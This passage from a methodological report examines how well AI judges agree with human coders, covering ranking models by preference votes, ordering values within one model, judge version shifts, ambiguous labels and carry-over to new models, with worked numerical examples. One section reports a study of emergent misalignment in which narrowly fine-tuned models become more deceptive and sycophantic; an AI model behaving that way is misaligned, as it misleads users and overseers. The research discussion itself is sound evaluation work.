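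In *JuStRank*, judges that did better on single pairs of replies were not always better at ranking models. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*. But *JuStRank* took its accuracy on single pairs from RewardBench, which uses different prompts from the ranking test and slightly different instructions to the judge. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to RewardBench, so the mismatch doesn't come only from the change from comparing replies to ranking models.

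Gera and colleagues also measured each judge's bias towards each model, defined as the judged win rate minus the human win rate, averaged over the model's opponents. Most judges strongly favoured Athene-70B and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Judges whose bias varied more from model to model tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56).

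Some judges exaggerated the gaps between models, a trait the study calls decisiveness. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90 per cent of the time. More decisive judges tended to rank models better (correlation 0.55), although their win rates were further from the human ones. Across judges, the size of the error in win rates was only weakly related to the quality of the ranking. A good tau therefore supports a claim that model A beats model B, but it is weak evidence of the gap's size.

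### Five judges on the same votes

The judges in *JuStRank* and the human voters saw different prompts. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) removed that difference by having five judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that users had already voted on. The comparisons covered nine models and 33 of their 36 possible pairs. Each judge saw every comparison twice, with the replies in opposite orders, and if its choice changed, its verdict was recorded as a tie.

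Before collecting these verdicts, Han and Kim registered a prediction that the median kappa would be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8. The prediction reflected the common belief that judges disagree with people on single items but still rank models well. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order, of 36 | Clear winners named, of 23 | Of these, correct |
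|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

The last two columns cover the 23 pairs for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. Kappa is low partly because the study left out tied human votes, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. Ties make up 12 to 22 per cent of a judge's verdicts.

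In this small group, the judges with higher kappas also ranked the models better. But the differences in kappa were slight, and kappas of 0.27 and 0.22 gave no way to predict that one judge would get two pairs wrong and the other six. The two larger Claude models matched the votes less well than the small one did. They aren't necessarily worse judges of quality, since they may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than the voters do.

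The judges' errors varied with the company that made the model being judged. Compared with the voters, Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models over other companies' by 17 percentage points, and Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19. Sharing a maker doesn't explain all of these errors, because Haiku 4.5 was harder on Anthropic's models than the voters were, and Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

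More verdicts didn't solve this. With samples of up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to settle reliably on the winner humans chose for 6 of the 23 pairs, Opus for 8 and Luna for 16.

Han and Kim then tested a common safeguard, accepting a conclusion only if a judge from another company reaches it too. They used the three small judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, 80 per cent of a single judge's conclusions matched the human winner, compared with 90 per cent of the conclusions two judges shared. All of the gain came from screening out Luna's mistakes. When Luna was one of the two judges, seven of the eight shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including one that both got wrong, so adding the second judge didn't help. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell which of these situations applies.

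The results for Luna may not be typical, because it ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons. Most importantly, each comparison has only one user's vote, so the kappas reflect both the judge's errors and that voter's quirks.

### Why weak agreement can still give a good ranking

The earlier judge with 85 per cent sensitivity and specificity ranked two models correctly because it had the same error rates on both. A much weaker judge can do the same if it codes enough replies. Suppose honesty prevails in 60 per cent of one model's replies and 40 per cent of another's, and a judge codes only 60 per cent of replies correctly, regardless of the model or the correct code. Its kappa is about 0.2, and it reports rates of 52 and 48 per cent. With 500 replies from each model, it ranks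 them correctly about nine times in ten, and with 2,000 it almost always does.

The human votes can also be noisier than the judge. Suppose that in every pair of replies, 65 per cent of users would prefer one and 35 per cent the other, and that a judge always picks the more popular reply. Its kappa with individual votes is only about 0.30. If model X writes the more popular reply in 80 per cent of pairs, it wins 59 per cent of the votes and 80 per cent of the judge's verdicts. The judge exaggerates the gap between X and its rival but ranks them correctly, and it takes fewer comparisons to do so than human votes would.

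This fits some of the evidence. Haiku and Flash-Lite identified the human winner on 22 of the 23 pairs with only 25 verdicts, while eight pairs required 50 or more human votes. It may also explain some of the decisiveness that Gera and colleagues saw, and they mention noisy votes as a possible cause.

Neither mechanism helps when errors depend on the model being judged. Luna scored Anthropic's models 24.5 points higher than the voters did, and averaging does not remove that kind of error.

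### Why a high correlation can flatter a judge

Judges and people disagree most often about pairs that are close in quality. Brocai and Becker argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) that these pairs often matter least for recovering a human ranking, so disagreement on individual pairs is a poor measure of a judge. This is reasonable if the aim is to recover the whole ranking. But the close pairs may matter most in a study of value priorities, which might compare the leading models of two companies or two versions of the same model.

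Suppose twelve models form three groups of four, and the groups are far apart in quality. A judge that orders the groups correctly but shuffles the models within each group at random has an expected tau of 0.73 and an expected Spearman correlation of about 0.90. It would look like a good judge of models, even though it would do no better than chance at ranking two models from the same group.

*Decentralized Arena* (2026), in which 66 models evaluate one another, reports a correlation of up to 97 per cent with human judgements. If that were a Spearman correlation, a typical model could still be four or five places from its position in the human ranking.

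Studies that look separately at models with similar performance, including one by Gao and colleagues, find that judges do much worse on them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that nine judges gave on a scale from 0 to 5. Among ten leading models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variation in scores on three of the four sets of prompts.

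Rank correlations are also hard to interpret when a study compares only a few models. With eight models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.93 and Spearman's correlation only to 0.976, even if those two are the models the study set out to compare. With nine models, Han and Kim found that every judge's tau was within the range expected if its disagreements with the voters were random. The ranking alone couldn't reveal the judges' preferences for particular companies, which were clear when Han and Kim measured those preferences directly.

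### When judges agree with each other

Many studies have few or no human labels and instead report that two AI judges agree. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is a favourable case. It studies emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. The study trained eight models this way on 13 datasets and measured how much more often each then showed eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy.

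Two judges from different companies, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, scored the replies. Their average kappa with each other was 0.80, and they put the eight models in the same order. Scores were widely spaced at both ends of the ranking, running from 0.565 for the most affected model to 0.001 for the least. Four models in the middle scored between 0.197 and 0.236, and some of these swapped places when the researchers changed the cut-offs for calling a reply coherent or misaligned, while the other four kept their ranks.

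The order of the extremes therefore probably does not depend on which of the two judges the study used. It is less certain that people would have produced the same order. One annotator labelled 425 replies from an earlier set of experiments, and on the part held out for testing, the judges' average kappas with that annotator were 0.59 and 0.60. Agreement was lower for deception (0.44 and 0.36), which showed the largest change on nine of the 13 datasets. The study had no human ranking of the eight models to compare with the judges' ranking.

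If the two judges' mistakes were independent, we would expect a kappa between them of roughly 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The actual kappa is 0.80. It was measured on a much larger set of replies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the judges often differ from the annotator in the same way. With labels from only one annotator, we can't tell whether the judges share a bias or the annotator made mistakes that both judges avoided.

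The same pattern appears in preference votes. In Han and Kim's data, all three small judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8 per cent of the comparisons where none of them declared a tie. If the judges' disagreements with the voter had been independent of each other, the figure would have been 3.5 per cent. They also cite an analysis by the Arena team in which, when all twelve judges chose the same reply, the voter agreed with them only 60.6 per cent of the time.

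Asking the same judge repeatedly adds little accuracy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that a small Qwen judge was 46.3 per cent accurate with one run and 48.2 per cent accurate with a majority vote over five, because it mostly repeated its mistakes. Panels of different judges also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent.

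Anand shows how far a ranking can depend on the choice of judge, however many replies the judge reads. Let V_m be the variance of scores between models, and V_mj the variance that arises because judges disagree about particular models. With one judge and unlimited replies, the reliability of the scores approaches

V_m / (V_m + V_mj)

On MT-Bench this ceiling was 0.80 for six current judges, and 0.60 when the group also included three others, one of them deliberately weak. It rose to 0.986 when the judges instead chose the better of two replies. Anand measured whether judges agree with one another, and his formula counts a bias they all share as a real difference between models. A design can therefore make judges more consistent without bringing them closer to people, so this result need not conflict with Gera and colleagues' finding that comparisons with a fixed reference model gave worse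 rankings than direct scores.

### From preference votes to value codes

Averaging works the same way for any kind of verdict, so a judge with mediocre agreement with humans on single replies may also rank models correctly by how often honesty prevails. But the figures from preference studies don't transfer to value codes, for at least two reasons.

A low kappa is weaker evidence against the judge when each human label is one user's vote. A careful study of values uses the majority label from several coders, which should be more stable, so a kappa of 0.2 would more likely mean that the judge misunderstands the category being coded. This inference is weaker if the coders disagree, but a study can measure their disagreement if it keeps their separate labels.

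Ranking models by quality may also be easier for judges. A stronger model's replies tend to be more accurate, more complete and better organised, so a judge can recognise a strong model from almost any of these signs. Gera and colleagues suggest that such shortcuts may explain part of the judges' decisiveness. A shortcut can produce the right ranking for quality, but the model with the clearest prose may not be the one that tells a daughter the truth about her father's chapter. A judge asked to rank models by honesty will rank them by polish instead if it assumes that polished replies are honest.

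A judge's performance can change considerably even between two tests of quality. Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the replies and found that most of the 16 judges they tested this way changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Three judges did so at least 2.4 times as often, while two leading judges did so less often. A good record on preference votes is therefore weak evidence that a judge can rank models by their values. The direct test is to have people code enough replies from each model to produce a human ranking, then compare the judge's ranking with it.

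### Replacing the judge with a newer version

Companies retire and update their models, so a team that adds new models to an old study may have to use a newer judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured how this affects scores by giving older and newer versions of three judges the same research proposals and instructions.

| Judge | Kendall's tau between versions | Share of the top 30 per cent that changed |
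|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.18 | 59% |

Some of this is noise, because a judge's ranking changes somewhat when it scores the proposals again. Tau between two runs of the same version was mostly 0.68 to 0.82, but only 0.34 for the older Mistral. In all three cases, changing the version reordered the proposals more than rerunning the same version did.

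The newer Qwen was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation, and the shift was mostly uniform. The newer Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fix its scores. The newer Mistral gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each one. It didn't give nearly everything the same score when it judged computer code.

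These are rankings of single proposals. A ranking of models would usually be more stable because each model's score averages many replies. But averaging doesn't remove a general shift in leniency. If a team scored model A with the old version of a judge and model B with a more lenient new version, B would gain an advantage unrelated to its replies. The team can avoid this by keeping model A's replies and rescoring them with the new version.

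A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive releases of the MiniMax models on four sets of human-labelled judgements and found no significant difference in accuracy between any release and the next. A team that changes its judge therefore needs to measure agreement again, because the earlier figure applies only to the version it was measured on.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of a judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before it replaces the old one. If the new version gives most items the same score, the team shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items differently, the team should score everything again or keep the old version. If it only shifts the scores up or down, a simple correction is enough, but correcting the new judge to match the old one will reproduce any bias the old one had.

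## Does agreement establish the order of values within one model?

Some studies examine how a single model orders its values, such as whether it tends to favour honesty over kindness and kindness over loyalty. A judge may recognise one value more easily than another, which would bias the order it finds. Such a bias cancels out in a comparison between models if it is the same for every model, but not in a comparison between one model's values.

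### From wins to an order

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, built such an order from 5,728 dilemmas posted on four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, and GPT-4o named the value behind each one. The researchers then grouped the 2,288 different names into four broad values: Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. Three models chose an option in every dilemma. For two values i and j, the win rate of i over j is

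R_ij = (dilemmas in which the model prefers i to j) / (dilemmas in which i and j conflict)

The overall score of a value is the average of its win rates against the other three:

R_i = (R_ij + R_ik + R_il) / 3

Sorting the four scores gives the model's order of values. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash all put Benevolence & Connection last.

These models returned only the chosen option, as in LitmusValues. When models answer freely, a judge codes which value won. For two values i and j, let m_i be the share of i's true wins that the judge codes as wins for j, and m_j the share of j's true wins that it codes as wins for i.

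Value i ranks above value j if its win rate is more than one half. Rewriting the earlier formula for a judged rate as a distance from one half, with Q_ij as the judged win rate, gives

Q_ij − ½ = (1 − m_i − m_j) × (R_ij − ½) + (m_j − m_i) / 2

If the judge misses the same share of wins for both values, the last term is zero and the lead only shrinks, just as the gap between two models shrinks when the judge's errors are equal. If the shares differ, the last term shifts the result towards the value the judge recognises more reliably. A judge that misses 20 per cent of honesty's wins and none of kindness's will put kindness ahead even in a model that favours the two equally.

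### An accurate judge that puts the wrong value first

Suppose a model answers 200 requests in which honesty and kindness conflict, and it actually puts honesty first in 110 of its replies. It words all of these honest replies gently. For example, it sympathetically tells a woman that no publisher would take her father's chapter. The judge mistakes a fifth of the honest replies for kind ones and codes every kind reply correctly.

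| | Judge: honesty prevailed | Judge: kindness prevailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: honesty prevailed | 88 | 22 | 110 |
| Humans: kindness prevailed | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 88 | 112 | 200 |

Honesty wins 110 to 90 by the human labels but loses 88 to 112 by the judge's. Yet the judge agrees with the humans on 178 of the 200 replies (89 per cent). Cohen's kappa is 0.78 and the correlation is 0.80, so most researchers would accept this judge.

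An even better judge could make the same mistake. If its only errors were to label 11 of the 110 honest replies as kind, it would agree with the human labels 94.5 per cent of the time but still count 99 honest replies and 101 kind ones.

The same judge could still compare models correctly. Suppose a second model words its honest replies just as gently, and honesty prevails in 130 of its 200 replies. The judge misses a fifth of those too and counts 104. It correctly finds that the second model favours honesty more than the first does and that the second model puts honesty first, but it gets the first model's order of values wrong. Evidence that a judge ranks models correctly therefore doesn't show that it can rank the values within each of them.

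The error grows when a study combines several pairs of values into one order. If the judge undercounts honesty by 11 percentage points against each of three other values, honesty's overall score falls by 11 points. Each of the other values gains 11 points in one of its three win rates, which raises its overall score by almost 4 points. The gap between honesty and each other value therefore moves by nearly 15 points.

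### How pooling hides the error

Most validation sets mix many kinds of conflict. Suppose the 200 replies above belong to a set of 1,000 that covers five conflicts equally, and the judge codes 190 of 200 replies correctly in each of the other four. The pooled agreement is then 93.8 per cent, which is higher than the 89 per cent for honesty and kindness alone but does not show that one of the five results is reversed.

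Breaking the agreement figure down by conflict helps only if there are enough replies for each conflict. If a validation set has 200 replies spread evenly over 20 conflicts, only ten involve honesty against kindness. If honesty prevails in five or six of those, a judge that misses a fifth of such cases will make about one mistake, which is too few to distinguish a systematic error from an isolated one.

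The same problem can go unnoticed with scores, because a constant offset doesn't change a correlation. If a judge rates every reply one point too high for kindness and rates honesty correctly, it will rank kindness above honesty in any model whose true averages for the two are less than a point apart.

### How researchers have validated value judges

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) studied how much an AI agent's expressed values shift when other agents argue for or against them. The agents answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 56 values taken from a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A judge scored how strongly each answer endorsed the value, from 0 to 10. Two people also scored 224 of the answers. The rank correlation between the judge and the people was 0.833, and their scores differed by 0.788 points on average.

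That is only four answers per value. A judge that ranked four answers at random would match the people's order once in 24 times. Four answers also give a poor estimate of bias. If the judge's errors follow a normal distribution, an average difference of 0.788 implies a standard deviation of about one point, so the standard error on the bias for each value is about half a point. The judge could easily be half a point too generous on loyalty and half a point too strict on honesty without the check revealing it.

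ValueFlow's main result is less exposed to this problem than a ranking of values would be. Liu and colleagues measured susceptibility, which is how many points an agent's score moves for each point of change in the other agents' average score. A constant bias on one value raises or lowers all its scores equally, so it doesn't change this slope. But if someone used the same judge to rank the 56 values by how strongly a model endorses them, the bias would directly affect the ranking.

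*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* reports correlations between 0.735 and 0.804, but the highest is between two AI judges. Between the main judge, GPT-4o, and three student annotators, the correlation was 0.748 for how closely a reply matched a value and 0.735 for how favourably it treated the value. The students' correlations with each other were only slightly higher, at 0.760 and 0.763.

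These figures come from 150 replies. The researchers calculated a correlation within each of ten values and averaged the ten. This is stricter than pooling the values, because the tendency of replies to endorse benevolence more than power can't raise the result. But a correlation within one value can't detect a constant bias in the judge's scores for that value, the kind of error that would change the order of the values.

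The study also subtracts each model's average score from all its scores. This removes a judge's general leniency towards a model, but not its leniency towards a particular value. Security ranks first for GPT-5.2 and third for Qwen3-Max, behind Universalism and Benevolence. If the judge overrated Security by the same amount in both models, that could explain why it ranks first for GPT-5.2, but not why the two models differ.

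The lowest correlation comes from Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. They adapted a model's advice to individual users' values and had a judge rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly each reply expressed each of 19 values. To check the judge, they had 51 people each rate ten replies on six values. Over these 3,060 ratings, the correlation between the human and judge ratings was 0.48.

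| Study | Values | Human-checked scores per value, on average | Judge–human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 56 | 4 | 0.83 |
| *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* | 10 | about 30 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | 19 | about 160 | 0.48 |

(The figure of 30 assumes that the students rated only the two values in each conflict, as the judge did.)

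The differences probably reflect the tasks more than the judges. ValueFlow's judge scored answers to yes-or-no questions about a single value, and some of the agents had been told to embrace or reject that value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge rated advice about situations where values conflict, which is much closer to deciding whether honesty or kindness took priority.

The 0.48 is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other about values, because Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the judge with individual people. If two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.4, even a judge that always gave the average view of a large panel would reach only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) with any one person. Poole and Jahanbakhsh cite earlier work that found moderate agreement between people about values. The very low agreement they found themselves, a kappa of 0.10, was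 about whether a reply's reasoning supported its advice.

Even a small bias in the judge can also matter. In their human ratings, telling the model which two values to emphasise raised the scores for those values by only 0.19 points, from 4.44 to 4.62. A judge that rated one value a fifth of a point too high would make an error as large as that effect.

### The judge's own priorities

A judge has to identify what is in the reply and then weigh it to decide which value prevailed. In the reply about the memoir, the judge might identify both the praise and the remark about the slow middle, as the coders did, but give the remark more weight than they did.

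*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two steps. Its 21 judges chose the better of two replies in 50,013 pairs and also compared the replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. When two judges preferred different replies, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the replies. In one case, all 19 judges found reply B more specific, and the 18 with consistent answers on insight all found reply A more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 on which reply was better.

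The researchers then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable for any one judge but differed considerably between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

Choosing the better reply leaves more room for taste than applying a codebook does, so these differences may be smaller for value codes. Agreement is also below the average on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy, at 64.2 per cent. A judge that gives a lot of weight to empathy might still code kindness as prevailing wherever a reply is sympathetic, and the study would attribute the judge's priorities to the evaluated model. A codebook can reduce this risk by splitting the judgement into separate questions, such as whether the reply states the bad news and whether it softens it, and combining the answers by a fixed rule.

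### Can coders and judge agree for the wrong reason?

Suppose that nine of every ten replies in a validation set are either honest and blunt or evasive and warm. A judge that scores only tone will agree with careful coders 90 per cent of the time, although it isn't measuring honesty. If the coders get tired and start going by tone too, agreement will rise further.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of texts that differ by one small edit. A valid judge must keep its verdict when the edit doesn't affect the measured property and change its verdict when it does. Neither condition is enough alone, because a judge that always gives the same verdict meets the first, and one that changes its verdict after every edit meets the second.

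The study applied the test to scientific claims that go further than their evidence. Some edits made a claim wider, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins". Others made it firmer, for example by removing "may". Control edits changed only the format, word order or level of formality. Three people read each pair without knowing which text had been edited, and the study kept an edit only if a majority confirmed its intended effect.

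Seven judges kept their verdict on 94.5 per cent of the control edits, but changed it on only 31.9 per cent of the edits that altered the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56 per cent of these changes, and Llama 4 Scout detected 9 per cent. The judges detected missing hedges least often, in 21 per cent of cases. Most of the judges are small or inexpensive models, so leading models may do better.

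The study didn't test value codes, but hedging often distinguishes an honest response from a kind one. "No publisher would take this chapter" and "some publishers might hesitate over this chapter" differ mainly in certainty, and a judge that overlooks this difference will often give them the same code.

A value study could use the same design. One edit would add warmth to an honest reply but keep its verdict that no publisher would take the chapter, and the judge should still code the reply as honesty. Another edit would keep the warmth but remove the verdict, and the judge should change the code to kindness. The judge in the earlier example, which miscodes gentle honesty as kindness, would fail the first test on about a fifth of the pairs.

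Good edits are hard to write. People confirmed only 96 of the 190 control edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The model that wrote them often padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a new claim.

The same researchers tested how often a program could agree with the labels using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and the number of hedges. Given pairs of replies from four public collections, it picked the one that the labels preferred in 55 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A judge with 85 per cent agreement is clearly doing more than this, but part of its agreement could still come from surface features. The program did best on MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes. Either these features swayed the voters, or the better replies tended to have them.

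In a fifth collection, where the labels came directly from how the texts were produced, the program was right on 99.6 per cent of pairs. Value studies would run the same risk if they asked a model to write one honest and one kind reply to each request and used those instructions as the labels. The two sets of replies might differ consistently in length or tone, so a judge could separate them without considering honesty.

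### What agreement means when more than one code is right

The human labels, which this report has so far treated as the truth, may not be the only acceptable answers. Two competent coders can read the same reply and reasonably disagree about which value prevailed, and one coder may find both answers acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls such a rating task indeterminate. When a study allows only one code per reply, coders have to choose between acceptable answers, and the judge may choose differently without misreading anything.

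Ambiguous replies could produce the same figures as the earlier example. Suppose that of the 200 replies, 75 clearly favour honesty, 65 clearly favour kindness, and 60 could reasonably receive either code. The coders choose honesty for 35 of the 60, which gives 110 in total. The judge chooses honesty for 13 of those 35 and matches the coders on every other reply, which gives 88. Agreement is again 89 per cent and the order is again reversed, although neither the coders nor the judge made a mistake. Honesty prevailed in at least 75 replies and at most 135, so we can't tell from the data which value comes first.

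Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of whether comments were toxic, another question on which people reasonably differ. The judge that scored best on the usual agreement measures performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected by allowing for several correct answers.

A study can also report agreement separately for replies that coders agreed on and replies they didn't, as He and colleagues did for their programmers' notes. On almost half of the notes, raters' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and agreement among raters on those notes was only 0.24 to 0.40. A judge sometimes appeared to do better than people on such notes, but selecting notes because people disagreed about them automatically lowers the agreement among people. A person put in the judge's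 place could show the same apparent advantage.

### Do neutral codes leave the direction intact?

One reply is that much of this disagreement is harmless, because coders may disagree about whether a value is involved but seldom about which way it points. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) provides both evidence for this reply and a direct test of it.

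In the study, 12 models each chose between two defensible recommendations in 50 medical dilemmas. Tags record whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In one case, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice. A statistical model then estimates how much weight each language model gives each value, based on the tags and that language model's choices.

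Although two physicians had reviewed every case, eight physicians who tagged the recommendations again without seeing the original tags agreed with those tags only 70 per cent of the time and with each other 59 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.527. In 83 per cent of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other didn't. Physicians chose opposite directions in only about 7 per cent of all comparisons, which supports the reply.

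But the order of values still changed for most models. Chandak and colleagues kept the models' choices fixed and replaced the 38 of 400 original tags for which most of the new annotators preferred a different one. The most important value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models, and the complete order of four values for only 2.

The researchers appear to have read the models' choices correctly, because a human reviewer agreed with the program that extracted them on all 50 replies checked. The instability came from the value labels. Some instability was expected, since several models had values with nearly equal weights. Grok 4, for example, gave 43 per cent of its weight to beneficence and 40 per cent to justice. But the test may understate the instability, because it kept the original tag for the 142 cases in which the new annotators had no majority.

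Neutral codes can change the order of two values because they determine which wins count. Suppose one coder finds that honesty beats kindness in 25 of 40 conflicts. A second coder thinks honesty wasn't at stake in 20 of those conflicts, including 18 that the first coder counted as wins for honesty, and codes all 20 as neutral. In the remaining 20, honesty wins 7 and loses 13. The coders rank the two values in opposite orders, even though they agree on the winner of every conflict they both count.

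This happens only if the neutral codes fall mostly on one value's wins, which could easily occur if a coder regards gentle honesty as neutral. If neutral codes fall equally on wins and losses, the order usually survives. Researchers can find out which is the case by recalculating the order from each coder's labels separately.

A check of whether labels are acceptable can miss this kind of disagreement. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, two of the researchers reviewed 800 of GPT-4o's value labels along with its reasons, and both accepted 92 per cent of them. This shows that the labels were usually reasonable, but people who hadn't seen GPT-4o's suggestions might have chosen different ones.

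### A correct count is a priority in one set of scenarios

Even if a study avoids all of these errors and honesty does prevail in 110 of its 200 replies, the result still depends on which 200 requests the researchers chose. If the father were thirty and had spent a weekend on the chapter instead of three years, the truth would hurt less, and the model would probably tell it more often. A set with many requests like that would give the same model a higher win rate for honesty. A better judge can't solve this, because it scores only the replies that the study collected.

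In the Reddit dilemmas, all three models favoured Security & Stability more often, and Exploration & Growth less often, when the dilemma came from a women's advice forum than when it came from a careers forum. The women's forum supplied 54 per cent of all the dilemmas, so the overall win rates partly reflect the choice of source.

ValueFlow offers a rough comparison between changing the judge and changing the questions. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same answers with a different judge, the order of the 56 values by susceptibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original order. With new questions about the same values, the correlation was only 0.60. Part of that drop may be noise, since the new set had five questions per value instead of ten.

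Some orders of values hold across different scenarios. All three models preferred Exploration & Growth to Benevolence & Connection in all four forums, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and forum. This consistency is much better evidence of a priority in everyday advice than a single overall win rate. But the same models might order these values differently when they advise a doctor or manage a company's accounts.

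## Does the validation carry over to new models?

An agreement figure describes how well a judge codes replies from the models in the validation set, but studies often use the judge on other models. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, students checked the judge on 25 replies from each of six models. The researchers then drew conclusions about ten models, but no person had coded replies to value conflicts from four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

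Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked eleven models about government measures that limit a human right, such as compulsory national service. A GPT-4.1 judge rated each written reply from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement), and two people checked it on 100 replies from six of the models. The six did not include Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemma 3, which endorsed the measures least in a small comparison with human raters, so the check could not have revealed whether the judge misread their replies.

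### How new replies cause new errors

A judge's errors depend on the replies it is given, and a new model writes different replies. For example, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares two automatic ways to detect refusals, using 50 hand-labelled replies to harmful requests. A program that looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" never labelled an answer as a refusal, but it found only 36 per cent of the refusals. A small safety model found 84 per cent. The program would work badly on a new model that declines in other words, even if it had worked well on one that always apologises.

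A trained classifier can have the same weakness. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) used a refusal detector trained on Qwen's replies for every model in the study, so that all were judged by a single criterion. The paper acknowledges that differences in phrasing may affect how well the detector recognises other models' refusals.

A new model may also write more replies that are hard for anyone to code. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the three human coders disagreed about replies that asked for clarification, or that mentioned a limitation and then gave partial help. The classifier labelled these replies as refusals. A model that often offers partial help could produce many more of these replies than one that either complies or declines outright.

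Small validation sets are unlikely to reveal whether a judge is less accurate on some models than on others. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used a GPT-5.5 judge to code how and why models refused in 3,200 replies, after checking the judge on 100. If a check of that size covers eight or ten models, it includes about a dozen replies from each.

There is some evidence that the difficulty of coding values and opinions also depends on which model wrote the reply. The two people who checked the judge for Samway and colleagues gave the same score to 56 per cent of the replies overall, but to only two of GPT-4o's eleven. Some of this difference is probably chance, because eleven replies is a small sample and GPT-4o was picked out for having the lowest agreement of the six models.

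*Framing the Narrative* (2026) has a much larger sample, in which three AI judges classified replies on political issues as for, against or neutral. Gemma 3 27B and Command A chose the same category for 73.0 per cent of replies from seven open-weight models. Including three closed-source models lowers the figure to 66.5 per cent, which implies that the judges agreed on only about 51 per cent of the closed-source replies. Gemma and Llama 4 Scout agreed on 70 per cent of the open-weight replies and, by the same calculation, about 40 per cent of the closed-source ones. Two judges who disagree on a reply can't both be right, so at least one of this pair must have miscoded at least 30 per cent of the closed-source replies.

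*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that safety judges' accuracy varies with the model they judge, although people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful.

### Different treatment or a different mix

Suppose a company updates a model, and the true share of replies in which honesty prevails over kindness is 65 per cent for both the old and new versions. Some honest replies are blunt, and others put the same verdict gently. The judge codes every kind reply correctly but misses some honest ones. The table shows two ways the judge's sensitivity could fall, based on 100 honest replies from each version.

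| | Blunt replies recognised | Gentle replies recognised | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| New version, if the judge treats it differently | 56 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 62% |
| New version, if only the mix of replies differs | 27 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 62% |

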